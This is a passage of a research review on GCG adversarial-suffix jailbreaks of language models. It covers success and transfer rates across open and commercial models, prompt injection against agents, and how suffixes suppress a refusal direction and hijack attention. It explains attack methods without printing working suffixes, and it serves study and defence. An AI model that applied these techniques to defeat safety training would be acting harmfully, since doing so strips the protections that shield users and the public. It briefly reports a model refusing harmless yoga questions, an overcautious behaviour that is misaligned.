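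Some of the suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues found one that contained what looks like an instruction to restate the request and begin with a word of agreement. This is roughly the trick that people had been writing by hand, even though the search started from an arbitrary string and followed noisy gradients. Other suffixes had much less recognisable structure.

### White-box results

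Zou and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt on two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one test, each method had to make the model produce an exact harmful string. In the others, it had to make the model comply with harmful requests, first using a new suffix for each request and then using a single suffix optimised on 25 requests.

| Test | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Llama-2: GCG | Llama-2: AutoPrompt |
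| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact string, new search for each | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| One request, new suffix for each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, the 25 requests in the search | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| One suffix, 100 held-out requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, did as well as GCG on the held-out requests to Vicuna, so it was enough to produce a universal suffix for a weakly defended model. GCG did better on Llama-2, seemingly because it chooses from a wider range of swaps. Two other methods, which work through embeddings, succeeded on at most 6% of the held-out requests.

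However, each universal result comes from a single suffix, so luck in the search could account for some of the gap between 84% and 35%. The results also depend on how success is judged. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply, and Nguyen and colleagues' later comparison shows how much a stricter judge can lower GCG's figures. The exact-string test avoids this problem because it checks only for an exact match, and GCG has a large lead there on both models. This is the clearest evidence that GCG is the better optimiser, though producing a fixed string is a different task from jailbreaking.

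Surprisingly, the universal suffix did better on Llama-2 than suffixes made for individual requests. It succeeded on 88% of the 25 requests it was optimised on, compared with 56% for the individual suffixes. Perhaps summing the loss over many requests steers the search away from strings that lower the loss on one target without getting the model to comply. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of requests.

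Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The researchers justified publishing in full by arguing that the techniques were simple, had appeared before in similar forms and would have been found by any determined team. They expected their examples to stop working after the disclosure, but did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

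### Does agreement lead to a harmful answer?

GCG's loss measures only the opening of the answer. Zou and colleagues assume that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply. Their high success rates show that this was often true of the models they attacked, and Carlini and colleagues had seen the same pattern with toxic text. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this pattern to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, leaving the model little ability to correct itself later.

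The assumption can fail. In a few of Carlini and colleagues' tests, Vicuna produced the abusive phrase and then took it back, in one case adding that it was only joking. *Foundational Challenges* suggests training models to backtrack in this way, by fine-tuning them on examples where the assistant starts to comply and then refuses.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether an agreeing opening leads to a harmful answer. Working with open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, they supplied the opening themselves instead of searching for a suffix to elicit it. This is one of the strongest known jailbreaks, which supports the premise that a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to comply. They then identified weights that contribute to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary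 tasks, and set them to zero. These made up at most about 0.001% of the model's weights. The altered models went back to refusing even after a harmful opening, so whether an agreeing opening leads to a harmful answer also depends on how the rest of the model works.

The gap also appears in results for GCG. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. They found that 93.3% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. This is an indirect test, because not every answer without a refusal phrase begins with agreement, but it shows that a suffix can remove the refusal without producing what the attacker asked for. An attacker still has to check the answers, because the suffix with the lowest loss is not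 guaranteed to be a successful jailbreak, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also notes.

### Cost and success on newer open models

The 2023 results are a poor guide to how GCG would do on the open models of 2025 and 2026. With GPT-4o as judge, Tan and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 4.0% of harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger model from OpenAI. The rate was 12.3% on a separate set of harmful coding requests. They attribute the low rates to size, on the theory that larger models are harder to optimise against. But size may not be the cause, because their three models also differ in developer and training, and GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before answering.

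Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, made a cleaner comparison by testing three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smallest to 73% on the largest, and the computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold. Much of that increase came from running a model about 15 times as large, so the larger model was harder to break, but not 20 times harder. They used a much shorter search than Zou and colleagues, so their percentages are not comparable with those of 2023, and a longer search might succeed more often. Both they and Tan and colleagues optimised for individual requests, so neither study tests whether universal suffixes still exist for these models.

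GCG also requires a lot of computation. To reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it needed more than 17 times as much computation as a set of handwritten jailbreak templates, which eventually succeeded on 94% of requests.

Extra safety training did not reliably help against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given additional reinforcement learning for safety. The success rate fell from 98% to 75% for an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, but rose from 36% to 67% for GCG. They suggest this happened because the safety training used readable attacks, whereas GCG finds strings unlike anything in that training. They did not test this explanation, and the result comes from one pair of models.

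## How far suffixes transfer between models

GCG cannot run on a closed chatbot, so an attacker has to find a suffix on another model and rely on it transferring. In 2023 suffixes often did transfer, but repeating the experiment on a wider range of open models gave much weaker results. Later studies have reported both high and very low transfer rates, depending on the search method, the source model and the target model.

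### The 2023 test

Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third using those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They used the same 25 requests for all three, then joined the three to make a fourth, longer suffix. They then sent 388 new harmful requests to five commercial models.

| Target | Plain request | With an instruction to open by agreeing | Best short suffix | Any of the four suffixes |
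| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude-1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its running text gives higher ones for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%).

The best short suffix on GPT-4 was one of the two Vicuna suffixes. On the other models, it was the suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco, which also worked on 29.1% of requests to GPT-4. This single string, found on four small open models, got four of the five commercial models to comply with between 29% and 47% of new requests, but it hardly worked on the fifth, Claude-2.

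The choice of source models seems to matter a great deal. On Claude-1, the better of the two suffixes optimized only on Vicuna models succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for the suffix optimized on both Vicuna and Guanaco models. But only one suffix was optimized on both, so some of the gap could be luck.

For GPT-3.5, most of the increase in the last column comes from the long suffix, which reached 79.6% by itself. On GPT-4, the long suffix reached only 24.2%, less than the short ones, because the model more often failed to interpret the input and replied with a request for clarification.

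The PaLM-2 figures are not comparable with the others because PaLM-2 was allowed eight random answers per request, while the GPT and Claude models gave one, with randomness turned off. If every request had the same chance of success on each independent attempt, a 36.1% success rate over eight attempts would mean about 5.4% on one. The single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 5.4% to 36.1%, depending on how unevenly the successes are spread over the requests.

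The 2.1% for Claude 2 is about eight of 388 requests. The paper also shows a harmful answer from Claude 2's public chat interface, but the researchers had to add a handwritten step before the request to get it, so the suffix did not transfer without help.

The suffixes also worked on nearly every request to several open models that weren't used to find them, including some with different tokenizers. On one of these models, Pythia-12B, an instruction to agree worked just as well, so the high success rate there is weak evidence that the suffixes transfer.

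When Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix using four models, transfer to the black-box models improved at first as the loss fell, then got worse as the search went on. The suffix was apparently overfitting to quirks of the source models that other models did not share. The suffix with the lowest loss may therefore not transfer best.

The researchers also caution that the high rate on GPT-3.5 may partly reflect the fact that Vicuna, one of the source models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its imitation than between independently trained models. The much lower rate on Claude-2 therefore does not prove that it was more robust, because none of the source models had imitated Claude. The researchers report that suffixes made on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate across several black-box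 models than suffixes from other sources. This shows that the source matters, but their explanation predicts a gain on Claude in particular, which an average cannot show. Imitation also does not fully explain transfer, since Claude-1 and PaLM-2 complied with more than a third of requests even though Vicuna had not imitated them.

### The 2024 replication

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. ("Trigger" is their word for a suffix.) Six of the models had gone through *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. Its forms include InstructGPT's reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. These six were two sizes each of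 Llama-2-Chat and Gemma, and two versions of Starling. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had learned mainly by imitating sample answers.

The team used the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They made three suffixes on each, using 25 requests from a version of AdvBench without the near-duplicates. To separate the effect of a suffix from a model's ordinary lapses, they reported the change in success rate:

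$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

If a model answers 8% of requests harmfully without a suffix and 30% with one, the change is 22 percentage points. Suffixes that lower the rate count as zero, so an average of zero means no suffix raised the rate.

The suffixes' average success rate was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one of the Starling models, even though the test used the same 25 requests as the search, which should have made success easier. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, neither of which had gone through preference optimisation. OpenChat-3.5 had not either, but the suffixes mostly failed on it.

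Meade and colleagues judged answers with Llama Guard, which may have missed some successes. It missed 60.9% of harmful answers in the comparison for *JailbreakBench*. But if there had been many harmful answers, it would probably have caught at least one. Nine suffixes and 25 requests give 225 answers per model. If ten had been harmful and Llama Guard missed each independently with probability 0.609, the chance of missing all ten would be $0.609^{10}$, or less than 1%. Transfer to these three models was probably very rare, if it happened at all.

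Making the suffixes on preference-optimised models didn't help either. Meade and colleagues tried each of the six models as a source, plus three pairs of them, and found no consistent transfer to other models. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Many of the suffixes did not work on their own source. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average change was 4 percentage points, or one request in 25. Two of the three suffixes made on both Llama-2 models together got no harmful answers from either.

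These results do not contradict the 2023 data. When Meade and colleagues reused the original requests and counted refusal phrases, they got similar success rates on the open models they checked and reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They matched the 2023 white-box results closely on Vicuna-7B but less well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where results varied widely across their three suffixes. The suffix that originally achieved 84% on held-out requests to that model may therefore have been unusually effective. They claim only that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models, not that no such suffix can exist.

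Preference optimisation may itself make a model resistant to suffixes, since one experiment suggests that learning to refuse is not enough. The team fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting imitation gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five test sets, compared with 1.0% for one of the Starling models. Yet a search on the imitation found effective suffixes within its first few steps, while searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat made slow progress.

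The wider comparison is harder to interpret, because the 13 models differ in much besides their safety training, including their system prompts. Llama-2 and Starling received a long prompt telling them to avoid harmful content, whereas Vicuna and Guanaco received a short, neutral one. Among the other models, only OpenChat received the same safety prompt as Llama-2. That prompt may explain some of the resistance, but not all of it, because Gemma resisted with no system prompt, and the imitation of Llama-2 was easy to attack although the team had trained it with the Llama-2 prompt.

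### What remains of "universal"

In the 2024 paper, four models are shown in detail, all trained by imitation, and a suffix that can break one of them will usually work on many requests to it. This largely supports Zou and colleagues' claim that one suffix can work on many requests. The paper's title means only that suffixes don't work on every model. Suffixes raised the four models' success rate on 25 new AdvBench requests even more than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics, which the search had not covered.

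The number of requests a suffix works on varies greatly, even on one model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 suffixes, each made for a single request on Gemma2-2B, on 741 requests. Most worked on more than their own request, but the paper's example of a universal suffix is one that works on at least 2% of requests, or about 15. That is much weaker than the universality Zou and colleagues were looking for.

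Some suffixes generalise far better. In experiments on Mistral-7B, *AnchorRep* (2026) found a suffix made for a single request that worked on 93.1% of others. It did better than suffixes with lower losses, which the paper suggests had overfitted to their own requests. Even a suffix from a very short search worked on 30% of other requests. *AnchorRep* concludes that this universality results from insufficient safety training, not from anything fundamental about language models. That is plausible, but results from Mistral-7B alone cannot establish it, since it was the most vulnerable model in the study.

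Universal suffixes can also be hard to find, even with full access to the target. Orgad and colleagues optimised a suffix for each of three open models, using 25 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the answers scored 0.29 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 for the requests used in optimisation and 0.28 for new ones. The suffix was only moderately effective, but it worked almost as well on new requests. On Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the scores were 0.05 and 0.03. Those models began to comply, but wrote about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips.

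*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested a suffix on new requests and on a larger model. The suffix, made on Gemma-2-2B with 22 requests, succeeded on 45.5% of them and on 31.8% of 22 new ones, according to the HarmBench classifier. On Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family, it succeeded on none of the original 22, though with so few requests that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. In the paper's other tests, transfer was also usually weaker to a larger model than to one of similar or smaller size.

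Some suffixes can reasonably be called "universal" on some models, if the word refers to requests rather than models. No study has found a suffix that works on every model, and Zou and colleagues' own result for Claude-2 showed that theirs do not.

### Transfer to fine-tuned descendants

Companies often fine-tune an open model for their own product without publishing the new weights. An attacker may know which open model the company started from and can use it to search for jailbreaks. To measure how well this works, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, took eight released chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned five versions of each on general instructions, mathematics or programming.

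GCG attacks made on a released model transferred to its own descendants significantly better than attacks made on unrelated models. Averaged over each model's five descendants, their success rate ranged from 9.4% for Llama-2-13B to 39.6% for Baichuan2-7B. GCG run directly on the descendants succeeded between 29.6% and 70.2% of the time. Depending on the model, attacks made with only the released version were therefore between about a third and just over half as successful as direct attacks.

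The paper counts a prompt as a success only if it works on both the released model and its descendant, but calculates the success rate over all prompts, including those that failed on the released model. When there are many such failures, the rate understates how much of the weakness the descendant inherits.

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. That would help attacks from every source, so it doesn't explain why attacks made on the released model usually did better against its descendants. In a second comparison, attacks made on the released model did not always do better. For descendants of Llama-2-7B, GCG suffixes from a group of models chosen without knowledge of the target's origin reached 40.2%, against 24.4% for attacks made on Llama-2-7B itself. The group did slightly better on one other model and worse on the remaining six.

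When a company fine-tunes a public model, keeping the new weights secret gives less protection than it would for a model trained from scratch. An attack designed for this situation reached success rates between 62.6% and 89.0%, so GCG's results are not an upper limit.

### Results on newer commercial models

Ordinary GCG suffixes soon did much worse on OpenAI's models than they had in 2023. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reports that suffixes optimised on many requests had a success rate of 12% on a later version of GPT-3.5 and 0% on a later version of GPT-4. The requests and judges differ from those of 2023, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from changes to the models. The paper's own system, a language model trained to generate suffixes, reached 96% and 12% on the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, respectively, but with 200 attempts per request.

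The best evidence that suffixes can still transfer comes from *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025). It introduces IRIS, an attack whose search also targets the model's internal signs of refusal, and reports success rates of 76% on GPT-4o, 86% on GPT-4o-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. The rates were lower on OpenAI's reasoning models, at 48% on o1-preview, 54% on o1-mini and 66% on o3-mini. If these figures are right, the failures of 2024 reflect the limits of GCG more than any general immunity in the target models.

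IRIS did much worse when another team tested it. *One Leak Away* ran it on eight released models, and it succeeded on between 13.6% and 42.4% of requests to their fine-tuned descendants, only a little better than GCG on most of them. This is surprising, because transfer to a close relative should be easier than transfer to GPT-4o. The two studies used different source models and counted success differently, so neither refutes the other, but the high rates originally reported for IRIS may depend on details of that experiment.

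*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but for prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. The researchers simulated assistants that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace messages. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the assistant reads and surrounds it with tokens optimised by GCG. The attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the instruction. Software checks this directly, for example by confirming that an email was sent, so no judge has to interpret an answer. The researchers optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then tried them on seven other models.

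| Target | Strings made for one task | Universal strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

Within the Qwen family, universal strings kept about half to three-quarters of their success, even on a model nearly 60 times as large. They almost always failed on models outside the family, although the researchers had picked cases in which the attack worked on the source model. Gemini was the exception at 7.7%, but the test had only 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, so one or two that always succeeded would be enough to produce that figure. Transfer also failed within some families, between the two sizes of Llama-2 and from Gemma-2-2B to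 Gemma-2-9B.

In these tests, a second language model wrote readable prompt injections and improved them using GPT-5's responses. About 5% of these attempts succeeded. Universal injections of this kind worked at least once in four separate tries on 30% of the combinations. GPT-5 resisted the optimised strings more completely, but nobody had adapted those strings to it.

These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The hidden instruction is often harmless in itself, such as sending an ordinary email, so the model has to detect that it does not come from the user. A model could be good at this and still comply with a harmful request from the user, or the reverse. The strings also came from running GCG on a single small model, not from a search like IRIS.

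No public study appears to have measured how well optimised suffixes jailbreak the leading commercial models of late 2026. Given the low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, suffixes from an ordinary GCG search on one small model are unlikely to work well on their successors. It is unknown whether a stronger search would do better, but the 2025 results for IRIS are a reason not to assume it would fail.

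## Why a suffix suppresses refusal and why some suffixes transfer

GCG scores a suffix only by how probable it makes an agreeing opening, so finding one that works does not explain why it works. The best-supported explanation, from research on the internals of open models, is that a suffix weakens an internal signal that normally leads to refusal, partly by drawing the model's attention away from the request. It is less clear why the same string does this in several models.

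### The refusal direction

A language model processes its input in layers. At each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of up to several thousand numbers that the layer updates and passes on. This list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that moving the activation along one of these directions strengthens its concept.

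Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

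They took these activations at the few fixed tokens that the *chat template* puts between the user's message and the model's answer. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least, and called it the *refusal direction*.

To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation the part that lies along it:

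$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 1), the part along the direction is 3, and removing it leaves (0, 1).

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused much less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because Arditi and colleagues could reduce or increase refusal by removing or adding the direction, it must affect refusal and not just accompany it. The direction is also fairly specific to refusal, since removing it barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics,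 though scores fell on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes.

The refusal direction is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Removing it also doesn't always stop a model from refusing. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% under its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. That model, at least, seems to have other ways of arriving at a refusal.

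### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They searched for directions that control refusal using gradients instead of comparing average activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures with positive weights also controlled refusal. They call the region formed by these mixtures a *cone*.

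Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because removing one in an early layer may weaken another in a later layer. The team searched for independent directions, meaning ones that stayed equally strong when the others were removed, and found several. Removing more of these together made Gemma 2 2B give more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original refusal direction. This suggests that the directions are not all versions of one mechanism, because removing the extra ones would then have added little.

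A suffix can also act on a refusal mechanism that the original direction does not capture. Wollschläger and colleagues ran GCG with the added aim of weakening one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes weakened it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) reconciled the two views in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those for dangerous requests, incomplete requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked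 for missing information.

Removing directions showed a larger difference. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction can therefore control refusal well even though the model's own mechanism has several parts. In studies of suffixes, the refusal direction is best treated as a useful but incomplete measure.

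A jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and jailbreaks that suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal remained. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence.

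These models compute each token's activation from only that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens, and any sign of harm in those activations stays intact. The suffix can only change how much of that information reaches later tokens.

### A statistical test of transfer

Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The activation at the last token before the answer aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the requests were run alone or with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it was much like the activation for a harmless request. Since random suffixes didn't have this effect, adding text isn't enough to explain it. But testing one suffix can't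 show why some suffixes transfer better than others.

Ball and colleagues studied that question on a much larger scale, using Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, or 10,000 in all. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs of request and suffix.

They describe each pair with three measures:

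- *Refusal connectivity* is how far the plain request's activation lies along the refusal direction.
- *Suffix push* is how much that amount falls when the suffix is added.
- *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activation in directions perpendicular to refusal.

Suppose again that activations have two dimensions and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A plain request has the activation (3, 1), and adding a suffix moves it to (1, 2). The refusal connectivity is 3, the push is 3 − 1 = 2, and the orthogonal shift is the distance from 1 to 2 in the other dimension, which is 1. In formulas, with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ again of length 1 and $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{a}^{\text{suffix}} - \mathbf{a}^{\text{plain}}$ for the whole movement,

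$$\text{push} = -\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{d}, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \left\| \mathbf{d} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} \right\|$$

(Ball and colleagues do not scale the direction to length 1 when they calculate the push, which changes its units but not the ranking of suffixes.)

They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each measure changes the odds of success, adjusting for how easy each request is to jailbreak and how strong each suffix is. A positive number in the table means success becomes more likely as the measure rises.

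| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. For Llama-2-7B, a push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.61}$, or about 37, if the other measures are average. That would raise a pair's chance of success from 1% to about 27%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the factor is only about 2.9, which would raise 1% to 2.8%.

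Suffix push predicts success in all four models and has the largest effect in all but Vicuna, where refusal connectivity matters more. Tested alone, connectivity was significant only for Vicuna, but it was also significant for Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression included push. One possible reason is that success depends on where the activation ends up, which depends on both its starting point and the push. For example, a request that starts at 3 and gets a push of 2 ends at 1, while one that starts at 5 and gets the same push ends at 3, still well on the side of refusal.

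Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. Analyzed alone, a larger shift was associated with more success in every model, but in the joint analysis the effect was negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that move the activation a long way probably tend to move it both away from refusal and sideways, so much of the apparent benefit of sideways movement may come from the movement away from refusal. For Llama-3.2-1B, the three measures and their interactions explain only 19% of the variation in success.

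In every model, similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in how well a suffix made for one worked on the other. This suggests that suffixes usually exploit something more general than a request's topic. The result may not hold for near-duplicates, such as AdvBench's many bomb-making requests, because the requests tested came from JailbreakBench, which spreads them over ten categories.

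The push could be an early sign of the outcome rather than its cause. Ball and colleagues measured it just before the answer, when the model's activations already largely determine whether it will open with a refusal. A suffix that made the model comply in some other way might still lower the measurement. This is less likely to be the full explanation because Arditi and colleagues changed refusal by changing the direction itself.

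Ball and colleagues' interventions provide only modest causal evidence. When they reworded requests, versions that lay further along the refusal direction were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Adding a reward for a larger push to the suffix search raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and too large a reward lowered it.

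In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used synthetic stories to find directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. They found that GCG suffixes shift activations along several safety-related directions. Reversing these shifts suppressed harmful answers without increasing refusals of harmless requests, which supports the view that the shifts help the attack succeed.

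Ball and colleagues studied transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. All three measures predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, and push again had the largest effect. No measure was a significant predictor from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

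A suffix that can break a well-defended model may be more than strong enough to break a weaker one. But the evidence for this comes from one pair of small models, and Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer from their preference-optimised source models. Using a well-defended source model is not enough if the search fails to find a strong suffix on it.

### How a suffix draws attention away from the request

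*Attention* is the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has many parallel units called heads, each of which gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B Chat that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Random suffixes did not have this effect.

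*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tests this idea more thoroughly, mainly on Gemma2-2B. The researchers took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking it to the chat template consistently stopped the attacks. Blocking it to other parts, such as the answer's opening words, stopped them only occasionally.

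The reverse experiment also worked. The team paired failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases the model then complied, so most of what the suffix needs to change is at the template tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something that may explain why these tokens matter. Signs of harmfulness are much easier to detect at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn than at the tokens of the answer.

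To measure how strongly a suffix takes over, the researchers split the attention output at the last template token into contributions from different parts of the prompt. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the whole output and $\mathbf{y}_T$ the contribution from part $T$, that part's *dominance* is

$$D_T = \frac{\mathbf{y}_T \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

The parts' dominances add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25. A part with a much higher dominance than the others *hijacks* the context, in the paper's terms.

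GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten ones that press the model to agree. In some layers, GCG suffixes accounted for nearly all of the attention output, and the request for almost none. More universal suffixes also tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The pattern persisted when the team measured dominance only in failed attacks, so the model's decision to comply doesn't fully explain it.

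A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained. The detailed work covers only small models, and the paper does not establish how hijacking relates to the refusal directions found by other researchers. It reports that weakening the strongest connections from the user's message to the template greatly reduced GCG's success, which a defence could exploit. The same account may not apply to poems, because a poem contains the request and has no separate suffix for the model to attend to.

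### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, investigated the idea that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this *shallow safety alignment*. (Qi also led the 2023 study of fine-tuning attacks.)

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

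$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{2:H} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make the product tiny by changing only the first factor. If the first factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001 while the second stays at 0.2, the probability of the answer falls from 0.1 to 0.0002. A suffix that raises the first factor back to 0.5 restores that probability to 0.1.

Qi and colleagues gave harmful answers to the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and to their base versions, which had no safety training. They then compared the next-token probabilities of each model's two versions at each position. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Llama-2-7B-Chat also began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

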